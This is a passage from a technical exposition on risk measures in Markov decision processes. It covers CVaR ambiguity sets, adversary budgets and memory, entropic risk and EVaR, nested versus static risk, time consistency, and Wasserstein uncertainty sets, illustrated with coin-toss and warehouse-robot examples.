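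$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\;=\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}^{\pi,Q}[R].$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is an ambiguity set, but it isn't rectangular. The adversary's choice at one step limits its choices at later steps, so methods that solve rectangular robust MDPs one step at a time don't apply directly.

The equality is guaranteed only for policies that make no random choices. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to choose between an action that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1. Its CVaR at 1/2 is 0, because the worst half of its episodes pay nothing. But its mean is 1/2 under every model in the set, because the adversary can change only the environment, not the agent's coin. In *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, Feinberg and Ding (2022) therefore state the equality for nonrandomised policies. They also prove that some nonrandomised policy always achieves the best CVaR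 in a finite MDP, so a designer optimising CVaR can ignore randomised policies. Their results also cover infinite episodes if the return is discounted.

### How much error a given level covers

For a nonrandomised policy, the equality gives a guarantee. If the policy's CVaR under the nominal model is $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi,Q}[R]\;\ge\;c\qquad\text{for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{Q}_\alpha.$$

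In the ten-round example from the first section, always playing $a_1$ has a CVaR at 0.1 of about 5.6. Its mean return is therefore at least this high under every model that makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely as the designer believed.

This guarantee covers only the mean. In the two-toss example, the mean under the worst-case model is 2/3, but the CVaR at 3/4 is only 5/9. The designer can read 2/3 as protection against bad luck when the model is right, or as protection of the average when the model is wrong. It doesn't protect the worst three quarters of episodes when the model is wrong.

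The bound $1/\alpha$ applies to events as well as trajectories. When $\alpha = 0.1$, no trajectory can become more than ten times as likely, so neither can any event, such as a crash in the third minute or a return below 5. No separate limit applies to how far the adversary can lower a probability. A reviewer of the 2015 paper noticed this and asked whether making good transitions less likely would be just as harmful. Chow and colleagues replied that the upper bound implies a lower one, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

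That reply is correct, but the lower bound it implies can be weak. An event with nominal probability $q$ has probability at least $1-(1-q)/\alpha$ in every model in the set, because the probability of its complement can grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, an event with nominal probability 0.95 still has probability at least 0.5, but one with nominal probability 0.9 can have probability zero.

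| CVaR level | Largest product of ratios | A 1% event can rise to | A 95% event can fall to | Equal ratio at each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 90% | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 1.58 |

The last column assumes that the adversary raises the probability of one transition at every step by the same factor. At level 0.1, the adversary can make a single transition ten times as likely, but it can make each of ten transitions in a row only about 26 per cent more likely. If the episode had a hundred steps, it could make each transition only about 2 per cent more likely.

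The adversary starts each trajectory with a budget of $1/\alpha$, and each transition divides the remaining budget by the ratio of the perturbed probability to the nominal one. Suppose the budget is 10 and the nominal model gives a 2 per cent chance of a crash at the first step. The adversary can raise this to 20 per cent. On trajectories with the crash, this reduces the budget to 1, so every later transition must keep its nominal probability. On trajectories without it, the ratio is $0.80/0.98\approx 0.82$, so the budget rises to $10/0.82\approx 12.2$. By making a good outcome less likely early on, the adversary can therefore make bad outcomes more likely later in the episodes where the good outcome still occurs.

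### The 2015 proposition and its budget

In their Proposition 1, Chow and colleagues show that CVaR at level $1/\eta$ equals the highest expected cost an adversary can cause when the product of its step-by-step changes never exceeds the budget $\eta$. They describe the budget informally as a limit on the "number of things that can go wrong". When the budget is small, the worst cannot happen at every step, although it can in a rectangular set.

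Their description resembles a model called "lightning does not strike twice", which Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed in 2012. It limits how often the nominal model may be wrong. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes it, the designer specifies a nominal model, a rectangular set of alternatives and a whole number $k$. At each step the adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities or replaces them with any others from the set, but it may replace them at most $k$ times in an episode.

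Chow and colleagues call the two budgets analogous. The resemblance is clear on a logarithmic scale, where the product condition limits the sum of the logarithms of the step ratios to at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. But this budget limits a sum of sizes, while the other limits a count, so the two can permit quite different errors.

In the ten-round example, the set for CVaR at 0.1 and the set that allows two deviations each include models that the other excludes. Playing $a_1$ fails with nominal probability 0.2 in each round. If the adversary may deviate twice and raise the failure probability to as much as 0.9, each deviation has a ratio of up to 4.5. Two in a row can give a product of 20.25, which CVaR at 0.1 does not cover. If the failure probability is instead 0.25 in all ten rounds, the largest product is $1.25^{10}\approx 9.3$, which CVaR at 0.1 does cover, but allowing this error as deviations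 would require $k=10$. The suitable set therefore depends on whether the designer expects a few large errors or a small error in every round.

The adversaries' budgets also change differently over time. A deviation cannot be recovered once used, but a product budget can grow when the adversary makes an outcome less likely, as in the crash example.

The agent in the 2012 model also sees how many deviations the adversary has used, which the policy in the CVaR problem does not. This makes the problem tractable, because the designer can add the count to the state and solve a problem with $k+1$ copies of each original state. But Grand-Clément points out that assuming the agent can see the count is a strong assumption. An agent that sees only the next state usually can't tell whether that state was drawn from the nominal probabilities or from others.

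The more serious difference is where the budgets come from. The reviewer also said the product budget seemed "non-intuitive/non-realistic" and asked whether it did anything besides help the mathematics. Chow and colleagues replied that the 2012 budget has a statistical basis. If errors occur independently with the same probability, standard concentration inequalities bound the number of errors on a trajectory, and a similar argument bounds the sum of their sizes. They said their own budget resembled this approach, but that relating it rigorously to a statistical model of parameter uncertainty needed further work.

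This is a large concession for a result meant to connect risk with modelling error. The proof shows that every $\alpha$ corresponds to a set of models, but not why a designer's data should support that set or any particular $\alpha$. Someone who uses CVaR at 0.1 because that level is customary has also chosen a budget of 10 by custom.

### Why the adversary needs a memory

In the derivation above, the perturbed probabilities $Q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)$ depend on the whole history. The 2015 paper states the result with a weaker adversary. In the June 2015 preprint, the adversary's changes depend only on the time and the previous state. The published version adds the previous action but still leaves out earlier states and actions, and it describes the perturbed process as a Markov chain.

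The equality fails under this restriction, as the two tosses show. The adversary must now choose a failure probability $a$ for the first toss and $b$ for the second, where $b$ cannot depend on the outcome of the first toss. The budget of 4/3 means that no trajectory may have a probability above 1/3.

The two trajectories that begin with a failure together have probability $a$, so $a$ can be at most 2/3, and $b$ has the same limit. The trajectory with two failures has probability $ab$, which can be at most 1/3. Under these limits, the largest possible value of $a+b$ is 7/6, reached when one probability is 2/3 and the other is 1/2. The mean number of successes is then $2-7/6=5/6$, which is above the CVaR of 2/3.

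| | Nominal model | Adversary without memory | Adversary with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Success on the second, after a failure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success on the second, after a success | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mean number of successes | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

Both adversaries treat the first toss the same way, and a failure there uses up the whole budget. After a success, the budget grows from 4/3 to 2. An adversary that remembers the success can then make the second toss fail every time. An adversary without memory would have to make the second toss fail more often after a failure too, which would exceed the budget.

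If both tosses must also use the same coin, as they would if the designer's estimate had a single fixed error, the lowest mean is higher still. The condition $(1-p)^2\le 1/3$ then requires a success probability $p$ of at least 0.423, so the lowest mean is about 0.845.

Chow and colleagues give the full proof in an appendix to the preprint. They first show, correctly, that the changes at each step multiply to a permitted factor for the trajectory. The error is in the next step, where they take the worst case over all permitted trajectory factors. This assumes that every such factor can be split into changes of the kind they allow, but the factors that remove only the trajectory with two successes can't be split without remembering the first toss. Neither of two published reviews mentions the error, and neither does the authors' reply. The restriction appears in both versions, so it is not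 just a misprint. The fix is simple, because the result is correct when stated with history-dependent probabilities, as it is in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

The adversary doesn't always need the full history, because the best reweighting depends on a trajectory only through its return. If the policy uses only the current state and time, the adversary needs just those and the reward earned so far. A designer can make the 2015 statement true by adding that reward to the state. In the two-toss example, the middle state would then record whether the first toss succeeded.

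Despite the slip, a designer who already has a CVaR policy can still use its CVaR as a lower bound on its mean under every memoryless model, because these models are a subset of $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$. But CVaR can be lower than the worst-case mean over those models, and the difference can change a decision. Suppose the agent could take a sure payment of 0.75 instead of tossing the coins. An agent that maximises CVaR at 3/4 takes the payment, because the coins' CVaR is only 2/3, while one that maximises the worst-case mean over the memoryless models tosses the coins, because that mean is 5/6.

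A designer who worries only about a misestimated probability gains nothing from considering the additional models, because a fixed coin is no more likely to fail after a success. The models make more sense when the state omits something that affects what happens next. In the hat example, the state omits the remaining tickets, which affect the next draw. A drone without a wind sensor would be another example if a calm first minute made gusts in the second more likely.

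Feinberg and Ding make the adversary's budget easier to follow by having the adversary remember a risk level $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. At each step the adversary chooses a ratio for every possible next state, none larger than $1/y$, and $y$ is multiplied by the ratio for the state that occurs. With two tosses, the level starts at 3/4. A failure raises it to 1, where no further change is possible, and a success lowers it to 1/2, where a ratio of 2 is allowed.

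Their theorem shows that a nonrandomised policy's CVaR equals its worst expected result against an adversary who tracks the history along with this level. The adversary may also need to know what the policy will do later, because a large budget is worth saving only for situations where the policy could lose a lot. The adversary can read these later actions from a fixed policy, but the dependence on them causes difficulty when the designer optimises the policy step by step. The value iteration that Chow and colleagues based on the same idea turned out to give only an optimistic bound on the best CVaR.

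## Choosing another risk measure, or applying risk at every step

The set of models that corresponds to CVaR isn't rectangular, which makes it hard to plan against. Other risk measures correspond to other sets, some of which are easier to handle. A designer can also keep CVaR but apply it at every step to the value of what follows. Researchers call this nested risk, as opposed to static risk, where the measure is applied once to the whole episode's return.

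### Sets and penalties

Researchers call a risk measure $\rho$ coherent if it has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if the return $X$ is never higher than the return $Y$, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to its value.
- Concavity: the mixture $\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y$ is worth at least $\lambda\rho(X)+(1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$, so diversifying never hurts.
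- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the return by a positive constant multiplies its value by the same constant.

A measure with the first three properties is a concave risk measure. (Papers that measure risk as a loss call it convex.) When there are finitely many outcomes, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains, both kinds are worst cases over models. A coherent measure has a fixed set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions, and a concave one has a penalty $c(Q)$ for each distribution $Q$:

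$$\text{coherent: }\;\rho(X)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[X],\qquad \text{concave: }\;\rho(X)=\min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X]+c(Q)\big\}.$$

With a penalty, the adversary may choose any model $Q$, but the penalty $c(Q)$ is added to the expected reward that the adversary minimizes. Restricting the adversary to a set of models is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside. Homogeneity requires this case, because $\rho(kX)/k$ is the minimum over $Q$ of $\mathbb{E}_Q[X]+c(Q)/k$, which would change with $k$ if a penalty between zero and infinity affected the result.

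Some ways of scoring risk have no such set or penalty. Mean minus variance has neither because it isn't monotone. A free ticket that pays 100 with probability one half scores $50-2{,}500=-2{,}450$, while having no ticket scores 0.

### Limiting divergence or charging for it

CVaR limits the largest likelihood ratio. Two other measures use the average of its logarithm, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $Q$ from the nominal model $P_0$:

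$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{\omega}Q(\omega)\log\frac{Q(\omega)}{P_0(\omega)}.$$

It is zero when the models agree and infinite when $Q$ allows an outcome that $P_0$ rules out.

The entropic risk measure is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson used in 1972. Its dual form charges the adversary for divergence:

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big]\;=\;\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\Big\}.$$

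To see why, let $Z=\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$ and let $Q^*$ be the model that multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-\theta R}/Z$. Substituting $\log(Q^*/P_0)=-\theta R-\log Z$ into the divergence gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\log Z+\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is the entropic risk. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved this equivalence for MDPs, showing that optimising expected exponential utility is the same as optimising the worst-case mean with a KL penalty.

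The entropic risk isn't homogeneous. At $\theta=1$, a fair coin flip that gives a reward of 1 or 0 is worth about 0.38. If the reward is 10 or 0, the flip is worth only 0.69 rather than 3.8. A designer who changes the units of reward must therefore change $\theta$ too.

The entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces the charge with a limit, which makes it coherent:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]:\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\le\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}=\sup_{\theta>0}\Big\{-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big]-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

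The second form takes the entropic risk at each $\theta$, subtracts a penalty, and keeps the highest result. If no likelihood ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$, the average log-ratio can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. EVaR's set of models therefore contains CVaR's at the same level, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR. The table shows the worst models for the first section's return, which is 0, 4 or 10.

| Return | Nominal probability | Worst model, CVaR at 0.1 | Worst model, EVaR at 0.1 |
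|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.835 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Mean | 8.6 | 2 | 0.73 |

EVaR's adversary makes a return of 0 almost 17 times as likely, which CVaR's cap of 10 forbids.

The entropic risk at $\theta=0.7$ has almost exactly the same worst model as EVaR here, but its value is 4.02, because the penalty adds 3.29 to the mean of 0.73. Its value is therefore not a lower bound on the mean in the way CVaR is. The bound depends on how wrong the nominal model is:

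$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\;\ge\;-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big]-\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\qquad\text{for every }Q.$$

CVaR and EVaR guarantee a fixed bound on the mean only for models inside their ambiguity sets. The entropic risk measure's guarantee has no cutoff, but it weakens as the divergence from the nominal model grows. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) recommend a penalty when the designer has no explicit ambiguity set.

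None of this changes the ranking of action C from the first section. C has zero probability of failing under the nominal model, so any model in which it sometimes fails has infinite divergence from the nominal one. Both entropic measures therefore value C at 9, as CVaR does.

### Splitting the penalty across steps

The likelihood ratio of a trajectory is the product of its step ratios, so its logarithm is their sum. Averaging that sum under $Q$ gives the chain rule for the divergence. For a nonrandomised policy,

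$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

In the entropic problem, the adversary can therefore pay for each change when making it. Each payment is added to that step's reward, and paying at one step doesn't restrict what the adversary can do later. The designer can work backwards from $V_H=0$:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[e^{-\theta\,(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s'))}\Big].$$

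This is the ordinary MDP recursion with a different kind of average. The adversary doesn't need memory either, because the reward already earned multiplies the weight of every possible continuation by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities.

Suppose an agent tosses ten fair coins in turn and its return is the number of heads. At $\theta=1$, each toss is worth 0.38 and all ten are worth 3.80. The adversary lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.27 at every toss, regardless of earlier results. This reduces the mean return to 2.69, and adding the penalty of 1.11 gives 3.80.

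For EVaR, $\log(1/\alpha)$ limits the same sum, which is the total divergence over the episode. The adversary can then increase the divergence at one step only by reducing it elsewhere, so the set isn't rectangular. A designer can still use the entropic recursion, because the second formula for EVaR subtracts a term from the entropic value that, for a fixed $\theta$, is the same for every policy. The best policy for that $\theta$ is therefore the one with the highest entropic value. The designer can solve the recursion for many values of $\theta$ and keep the policy with the highest value after the subtraction. For the ten tosses, EVaR at 0.5 is about 3.16.

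### What discounting changes

Discounting reduces later rewards, but under the chain rule the divergence at every step still counts in full. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a change of model twenty steps into the episode incurs the same penalty for the adversary as one at the start, but the loss it causes is multiplied by $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The adversary therefore gains less from later changes. In the recursion, the degree of risk aversion at step $t$ falls from $\theta$ to $\theta\gamma^t$.

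As a result, the agent can act differently in identical situations. Suppose it chooses in every round between a sure 0.4 and a fair coin that pays 1 or nothing, with $\theta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. It takes the sure payment in the first two rounds. By the third, its risk aversion has fallen to 0.81, which makes the coin worth slightly more than 0.4 to it, so it gambles from then on.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this drift by discounting the penalty as well. Their soft robust MDP lets the adversary choose transition probabilities $\hat P_t$ at every step and scores a policy by

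$$\min_{\{\hat P_t\}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,D\big(\hat P_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the penalty for leaving the nominal model. (Some authors use "soft robust" for a different method, which averages over several models with a prior.) If $D$ is the KL divergence divided by $\theta$, the optimal value satisfies

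$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[e^{-\theta V(s')}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\theta$ stays the same at every step, so the agent needs only one rule for all times and takes the sure 0.4 in every round. But $V$ is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted return. A designer who chose $\theta$ by judging what sure payment is as good as the whole discounted return should use the version in which risk aversion falls over time.

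### Nested risk as a rectangular robust MDP

The soft robust recursion already applies a risk measure to the next state's value at every step. Other measures can take its place. For a finite episode without discounting, nested risk scores a policy by

$$\rho\big(r_0+\rho(r_1+\rho(r_2+\dots))\big),$$

where each inner $\rho$ uses the probabilities that apply once the agent has reached that step. If $\rho$ is coherent, it is a worst case over some set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions. The recursion for the best policy is then

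$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big),$$

which is the equation for a robust MDP with a rectangular set. For nested CVaR, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every $p$ with $p(s')\le P_0(s'\mid s,a)/\alpha$. For nested EVaR, it contains every $p$ whose divergence from the nominal distribution is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$.

Conversely, every robust MDP with a separate set of next-state distributions for each state and action is also a nested risk problem, because the worst-case mean over any fixed set of such distributions has all four coherence properties. The designer can use a stricter risk measure for actions with little data and a milder one for well-tested actions, which a static CVaR level does not allow.

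Several papers prove versions of the equivalence under different assumptions. Osogami proves it for iterated risk measures built from certain coherent risk measures, with a concave function describing how far the robust model may deviate from the nominal one. For CVaR, that function can be $\min\{1,p/\alpha\}$, the highest probability the adversary can give to an event with nominal probability $p$.

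*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) allows continuous states and unbounded costs but requires a finite horizon. The designer knows how a random disturbance, such as a gust hitting a drone, affects the system, but doesn't know the disturbance's distribution. Under the nominal model, disturbances are independent across steps. The adversary sees the agent's action before choosing a distribution. It can't give positive probability to events that have zero probability under the nominal model, and a bound limits how strongly it can reweight the rest.

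When the state is a single number, they give conditions under which the worst case at each step is a spectral risk measure. This is a weighted average of the quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, and CVaR is one example. If a larger disturbance is also always worse, the adversary chooses the same distribution in every state, so the designer can find that pessimistic distribution and solve an ordinary MDP with it.

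Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers concave measures as well as coherent ones. It assumes finitely many states and actions, discounting over an infinite horizon, policies that depend only on the current state, and risk that comes only from the transitions. Under these conditions, the soft robust value equals the risk-sensitive value for every such policy, and the optimal values are also equal. If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the soft robust MDP becomes the standard robust MDP.

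Earlier definitions of nested risk in MDPs count the agent's randomised choice of action as part of the risk, which makes the ambiguity set depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues instead average over that choice outside the risk measure, so the set stays fixed. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

The adversary's memory mattered for static CVaR, but it doesn't matter here. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) proves this for discounted, infinite-horizon problems with uncertainty sets that are rectangular in states and actions. The same one-step equation holds whether the adversary remembers the history, knows only the state and time, or must keep one model throughout.

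However, a one-step recursion doesn't always imply a rectangular set. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (Achab and Neu, 2021) splits each state into a worst-case and a best-case copy. This method is closely tied to CVaR, but the corresponding robust MDP falls outside the usual rectangular classes.

### What ten tosses cost

The ten fair tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. The worst 512 are the 386 sequences with four or fewer successes and 126 of those with five. Together they contain 1,930 successes, so static CVaR at 0.5 is $1930/512\approx 3.77$.

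Nested CVaR at 0.5 is 0. The worst half of the last toss's outcomes consists entirely of failures, so that toss is worth nothing, and the same is true of each earlier toss. At every step the adversary can double the probability of failure from $1/2$ to 1, which raises the probability of ten failures in a row from $1/1{,}024$ to 1. Applying the budget of 2 at every step, instead of once to the whole trajectory, increases the total budget to $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

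The result also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. Suppose someone tosses the coins out of sight and reports only the number of successes in each batch. Nested CVaR then applies once per report:

| Reports per episode | Tosses per report | Largest trajectory ratio | Nested CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3.77 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |

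The distribution of the return is the same in every row. Nested CVaR is not law-invariant, which means its value doesn't depend only on that distribution. An engineer faces the same problem when choosing how often an agent acts. If a drone corrects its course ten times a second instead of once, the engineer applies the risk measure ten times as often, even if the drone's flights turn out the same.

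A milder level at each step offsets some of this. For ten tosses reported singly, nested CVaR at about 0.80 equals static CVaR at 0.5, which is 3.77. For a hundred tosses, the matching nested level is about 0.93. The step level that matches a given static level depends on the length of the episode and, in most problems, on the policy as well.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to state A or state B. B gives a return of 5 for certain, while A gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Static CVaR at 0.5 is 4.5, because the worst half of the episodes includes A's failures. Nested CVaR at 0.5 is 5, because the CVaR is 8 at A and 5 at B, and the worse half of those two equally likely values is B's 5.

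The static adversary does more damage because making A unlikely frees enough of its budget to raise the probability of failure in A to 1, ten times the nominal value. The nested adversary can only double the nominal value. Nested risk is usually too cautious when many small risks accumulate, but it can understate the risk of a rare failure inside a branch that looks good overall.

### Plans that look wrong midway

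The main argument for nested risk is time consistency. A plan is time-consistent if an agent that later applies the same objective to the rest of the episode has no reason to change it. Plans that maximize mean return are time-consistent, but plans that maximize static CVaR may not be.

Suppose the first step is lucky or unlucky with equal probability. After a lucky step, the episode's return is 10. After an unlucky one, the agent can choose a certain return of 3 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

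| Plan after an unlucky step | Static CVaR at 0.5, from the start | CVaR at 0.5, after the unlucky step | Nested CVaR at 0.5, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble | 4 | 0 | 0 |

From the start, the unlucky episodes are the worst half, so CVaR is their average return, which gambling raises from 3 to 4. If the agent recalculates CVaR after the unlucky step, it averages only the worst half of the remaining outcomes, where the gamble pays nothing. It will then cancel the gamble, and the CVaR from the start drops back to 3.

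Nested risk can't produce such a reversal, because its value at the start is computed from the values at later steps. Rectangular sets have the same structure. Ou and Bi describe three definitions of rectangularity. The one Shapiro proposed in 2016 requires the worst case over a whole episode to equal a chain of one-step worst cases. Bäuerle and Glauner trace the condition to economic research on ambiguity aversion, where it makes preferences recursive and therefore time-consistent.

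According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, under fairly general assumptions the entropic risk measure is the only one that is both time-consistent and law-invariant. Its limiting cases are the mean and the worst possible outcome, and only these two remain if the measure must also be coherent. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel similarly argue that using Bellman's principle, the basis of solving a problem backwards, determines how risk in the return can be taken into account.

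### Choosing between static and nested risk

Nested risk suits systems that replan. If an operator or a planning program recomputes the policy during the episode, a static CVaR plan may never be carried out, and its value at the start is then misleading. Nested risk is also easier to solve, because its policy depends only on the current state and, in a finite episode, the time, whereas a static CVaR policy generally also depends on what happened earlier in the episode. If the model can be wrong in a new way at each step, a rectangular set describes the error better than a shared budget does.

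Static risk suits a designer who can commit to a policy and cares about complete episodes. A CVaR of 3.77 at level 0.5 means that the worst half of episodes will average 3.77 successes if the model is right. Nested CVaR can't be interpreted this way, and its adversary may be implausibly strong. Wang and colleagues warn that an overly strong adversary makes an agent prepare for unrealistic cases and act too cautiously.

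The reversal midway is sometimes acceptable too. In the example, the gamble improves the average of the worst half of episodes, and an agent that no one will interrupt has no reason to give up that improvement. But if each episode is a patient's treatment, a patient who has just had the unlucky step may reasonably object to a gamble that makes sense only when judged from the start.

The entropic measure avoids the conflict if its penalty suits the problem and the designer can choose $\theta$. Otherwise, static CVaR is the better default for judging policies, even if the designer computes them with nested risk. The designer can solve the nested problem at several per-step risk levels, simulate each resulting policy under the nominal model, and keep the one with the highest static CVaR. In the last example, the sure 3 is optimal under nested CVaR at level 0.5, but at any level above about 0.86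 the optimal plan is the gamble, which is the best plan by static CVaR at 0.5.

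## Checking whether the implied models cover the error feared

CVaR's lower bound on the mean holds only for the models in its set, but papers that recommend CVaR often omit this qualification. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, states that optimising CVaR introduces robustness to model misspecification. Whether it does depends on the kind of misspecification, and some common kinds fall outside the set at every practical CVaR level.

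A warehouse robot can show most of them. It crosses the building in 200 steps, and its wheels sometimes slip.

### Transitions the model rules out

Suppose part of the route runs beside the edge of a loading dock. In the designer's model, the robot always stays exactly 1 metre from the edge, but in reality worn wheels sometimes carry it over.

The nominal model assigns probability zero to a fall. As Godbout and Durand note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), CVaR's perturbations only multiply probabilities, so the probability of a fall stays zero at every level of $\alpha$, as it did for a failure of action C.

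Some sets that designers build for robustness from the start have the same gap. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider an adversary who may choose any next-state distribution within a given KL divergence of the nominal one. If the nominal next state is certain, every other distribution has infinite divergence, so the adversary has to keep the nominal model. The robust calculation then gives the same answer as the ordinary one, however large the permitted divergence. Ou and Bi list this restriction as a limitation of φ-divergences, the family to which KL belongs. (Not every member has it. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, lets the adversary move probability to new outcomes.)

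The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by measuring how far probability has to move. In its simplest form, the distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\min_{X\sim\mu,\;Y\sim\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,Y)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and the minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes of $\mu$ with outcomes of $\nu$. If the adversary may move the robot's next position by 0.2 metres in this sense, it can shift the robot 20 centimetres towards the edge every time. It can also move one fifth of the probability a full metre, so that the robot goes over the edge one time in five.

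To use a Wasserstein set, the designer has to supply a distance between states. This is easy for positions on a floor, but it is much less obvious how far "holding the parcel" is from "parcel dropped". *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) recommends KL-type sets for designers who are confident they know which transitions can occur. A KL set then leaves out impossible transitions that a Wasserstein set might include.

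Wang and Blanchet found that Wasserstein sets can also limit how steep the value function is. In one version of their example, a state between 0 and 1 doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and the rewards make the value of state $x$ equal to $\sqrt{x}$. This function becomes infinitely steep near zero, so a planner that estimates a state's value from its neighbours can be badly wrong. A KL set leaves the function unchanged because the dynamics are deterministic, but a Wasserstein set of radius $\delta$ bounds its slope. If the nominal predictions at two nearby states are a distance $\rho$ apart, the adversary's set at one state fits inside the set of radius $\delta+\rho$ at the other. Increasing the radius from $\delta$ to $\delta+\rho$ lowers the worst case by at most an amount proportional to $\rho/\delta$, so the bound weakens as $\delta$ shrinks.

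A designer who wants to keep CVaR can instead give the fall a small probability in the nominal model. To cover a true fall probability of $f$, the nominal probability must be at least $\alpha f$. At $\alpha=0.1$, covering a true probability of 20 per cent requires a nominal probability of 2 per cent. This works for one dangerous step. But if the robot spends all 200 steps beside the edge, 2 per cent per step means that it falls in 98 per cent of nominal episodes, which makes the model useless for planning.

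Adding Gaussian noise to the robot's position doesn't help much either. It gives every position some probability, but with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an error of a metre is ten standard deviations from the mean. The adversary could make such an error likely only if $\alpha$ were around $10^{-23}$.

### Noise sets the width, and data do not

Now suppose the robot is away from the edge and earns 1 for every step without a slip. The designer estimates the slip probability at 5 per cent, so the nominal mean return is 190. The worst twentieth of episodes average about 17 slips, so CVaR at 0.05 is about 183.

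The table compares this figure with a worst-case mean, calculated with the slip probability at the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Steps in the data | Slips observed | Interval for the slip probability | Worst-case mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 177 | 183 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 182 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 187 | 183 |
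| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 189 | 183 |

The estimate is 5 per cent in every row, so CVaR stays the same. This CVaR is too high to be a safe lower bound with 100 steps of data, but with 10,000 steps it is lower than the remaining uncertainty about the model justifies.

The two figures nearly agree at 200 steps, which is the length of one episode, and a rough calculation shows why. For an episode of $T$ steps, a slip probability $p$ and $n$ steps of data, the two margins below the nominal mean are approximately

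$$\text{CVaR at 0.05: }\;2.06\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)},\qquad \text{confidence interval: }\;1.96\,T\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

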